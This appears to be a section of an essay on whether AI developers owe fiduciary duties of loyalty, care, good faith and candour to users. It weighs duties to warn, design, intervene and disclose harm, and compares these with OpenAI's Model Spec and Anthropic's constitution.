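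Lange accepts that control over someone's important interests is not enough to create a fiduciary duty, because employers have such control without being fiduciaries. There must also be an express or implied undertaking to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Developers give this undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship seems attentive and concerned for the user, which encourages the user to depend on it. In Lange's view, a sentence in the terms of service does not necessarily cancel an undertaking that the product renews in every conversation.

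A developer either is a fiduciary or is not, but how demanding its duties are depends on the product's purpose, how much users disclose and how long they use it. Lange thinks the developer of a general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months is a fiduciary. The developer of a tool used once probably is not, so the translator who asked a single question about tax would need another basis for a claim on the developer.

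Four duties follow:

- **Loyalty** forbids a developer to let its interest in keeping people online shape the assistant at their expense.
- **Care** requires informed and competent decisions, which includes finding out what users are suffering.
- **Good faith** limits the purposes for which a developer may change a system that people already use.
- **Candour** requires it to tell users about important facts and changes, before they start and afterwards.

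A developer can breach its duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on judgement affected by such a conflict of interest. A developer should eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

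The duty of care is the most important of the four for harm that goes unrecorded. Someone who reads their own conversation one message at a time may not notice a change that takes months, but the developer could see it in data from many users. Lange concludes that the developer has an "obligation to know", which it breaches if it could have detected an accumulating harm and did not try, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Developers would need to monitor for gradual changes as well as emergencies, and write down what they will do when they find a problem. This monitoring might reveal the gradual harms that incident databases miss. If a developer claims that monitoring is too expensive, outside reviewers should be able to examine its costs and publish their findings.

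The implied undertaking is the argument's most doubtful step. A friendly, attentive manner, like a shop assistant's, is good evidence that a company wants people to use its product, but weaker evidence that it has agreed to put their interests before its own, especially if it also tells them not to treat the product as their only source of truth. The argument is most convincing for companion chatbots, whose apparent concern is a large part of what the company sells, and less convincing for coding agents. It may not cover the lawyer at all, because Lange leaves open how the duties apply in employment.

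Lange's account also limits paternalism. Suppose a developer decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often, announces the change in advance and accepts a fall in use. Lange considers this a breach of good faith, because users did not sign up for the developer's idea of what is good for them. The duty of care still calls for action when monitoring reveals real harm, but someone then has to decide whether a user has lost the ability to judge the situation or wants something the developer dislikes. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could check those decisions.

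### Objections to the fiduciary account

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries", by analogy with doctors, lawyers and accountants. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argued that this would address only a small part of the problem with online platforms and could conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. They worried most that a reassuring label would make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early.

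*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) disputes the point about shareholders. Directors must keep a company within the law even if breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would restrict what the company may do for its shareholders. This is a good answer if legislators create the duty, but it does not help much if the duty is only moral, since shareholders can then press directors to ignore it.

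Lange replies to Khan and Pozen by limiting the duties to extended use of AI assistants and offering them as an addition to regulation. This does not remove the worry about complacency, because Lange concedes that developers might adopt a few of the recommended measures and claim to have complied while the conflict of interest remained. Publishing the results of outside reviews would make this harder, but only if the reviewers were really independent.

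Privacy is a more direct problem, because a company can't look for harm in conversations without examining them in some way. Lange acknowledges that the obligation to know gives developers more power over users. A developer may legitimately choose a design that prevents it from reading conversations, but not in order to avoid learning about harm. This distinction depends on the company's motives, which may be mixed and which outsiders can rarely verify. Tools that report only patterns across many conversations, like the one Anthropic used to study disempowerment, reduce the privacy problem but don't eliminate it.

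A developer cannot monitor how people use a model that they download and run on their own computers. Lange leaves open whether anyone owes fiduciary duties in such cases. Since the duties depend on control, this suggests that the original developer owes much less once it has released the model. It can still test the model before release and describe the failures it finds. A company that builds a companion app on the downloaded model takes over control and most of the duties.

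Users' interests can also conflict. A cautious answer that protects the distressed man may frustrate a nurse who asks the same question, yet under fiduciary theory an adviser should normally serve each client fully. Lange leaves this conflict for later work. A developer can reduce it by responding to context, such as signs of mania earlier in the conversation, or by letting adults change the defaults. The developer will still be too cautious with some users and not cautious enough with others, and a duty of loyalty to each user does not determine how many users it may frustrate to protect one.

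### Four duties a developer might have

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "protecting users" as a single duty. A developer could have a duty to warn people, to design its product against foreseeable over-reliance, to intervene in what a particular user is doing, or to record and disclose harm. For the three users, these would require quite different things:

| Duty | Programmer | Distressed man | Lawyer |
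|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Explain that full access can lead to deleted files, and how often it has | Tell him that the chatbot cannot judge whether he is ill | State how often the tool invents or misdescribes cases |
| Design | Keep backups and a sandbox on by default | Train the chatbot not to endorse delusions | Link each citation to the full decision |
| Intervene | Block a deletion that the programmer has approved | End the conversation or alert someone | Withhold the brief until the lawyer has opened each case |
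| Record and disclose | Publish the number of reported deletions | Publish the number of complaints about psychiatric harm | Publish the number of false citations that customers report |

Mill would have accepted the duty to warn. He thought the state could make sellers label a dangerous drug, because no buyer could want to be unaware that it is poisonous. But general warnings seem to do little to reduce reliance, so a company that has only posted one has not helped its users much.

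Design can protect people without overruling them. A programmer who can turn off a default sandbox keeps the choice and loses a few seconds, as does a user whose agent asks before it deletes anything. Even opponents of paternalism can accept such a pause. According to *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg allowed temporary intervention when it is "necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not". A chatbot that asked why someone wanted to replace chloride would be checking whether the choice was voluntary.

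A duty to intervene is the most controversial, because it may require the developer to act against the user's wishes. The argument for intervening is strong in the case of the distressed man, whose refusal of medication may not be voluntary. But ending the conversation may make him feel abandoned, and alerting his family or the police reveals something he said in private. The argument is weak for the programmer and the lawyer, who can understand the risk and decide for themselves.

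Someone who rejects a duty to intervene can still accept a duty to record and disclose harm. A programmer who learns that, say, 40 of every million users who gave an AI system full access last year reported a serious loss can still grant that access, but the decision is better informed. People who say that adults should weigh their own risks have a particular reason to want such figures published, because adults have little information about those risks without them.

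They might object that a law forcing companies to disclose such figures would restrict the companies' freedom, but Mill's principle permits force to prevent harm to others, and a company that conceals a known danger from its customers harms them. Privacy is a better objection. It weighs heavily against a duty to search every conversation for signs of injury, but much less against a duty to count the complaints users choose to send. A company could accept this smaller duty while rejecting both Lange's obligation to know and any duty to intervene.

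The companies that collected complaints best would look worst, as with carmakers' crash reports, so companies would also have to publish how many people used the product and how they gathered the complaints. The reports should include users who relied on the product foolishly, because a record that someone was hurt is not a judgment about whose fault it was.

### What the companies' own guidelines ask of their models

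OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both try to balance users' welfare against their freedom. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". It made as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

The same version describes risks that closely resemble the self-inflicted harms in this report. In one example, a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files. In another, it gives the wrong dose of a medicine. To reduce such risks, OpenAI wanted the assistant to ask clarifying questions, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. These instructions correspond to the duties to warn and to design.

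OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe several related changes. In September 2025 the company told agents to prefer reversible actions, and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In October it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

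OpenAI placed the section on real-world ties at its highest level of authority, so no user can override it. An adult who knowingly wanted a chatbot as their only companion could not get one that encouraged this. Mill would probably have called this rule paternalistic if a government had imposed it. Feinberg's approach offers a defence, because a wish to depend entirely on a chatbot may come partly from talking to it. This defence is weaker for someone who wanted such a companion before they used one.

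In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and doing work they can rely on. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. A distressed adult who insists on being left alone is one such hard case.

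Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long statement of the values the company wants its model to have. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing and not to encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming might. If a person wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This is close to Feinberg's view, although a model has limited means of judging mid-conversation how voluntary a choice is.

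OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the ideals in its constitution.

Good behaviour by a model would not settle what the company owes users either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent on the product that does them no good. Lange would welcome the aim, but would still ask who checks it and whether the staff who decide how ChatGPT behaves are insulated from people who need it to grow. The guidelines are also mainly instructions to models, and a model cannot fulfil a company's duty to record and disclose harm. OpenAI or Anthropic could train a model that followed them perfectly and still never publish how many users had reported an injury or a deleted folder.
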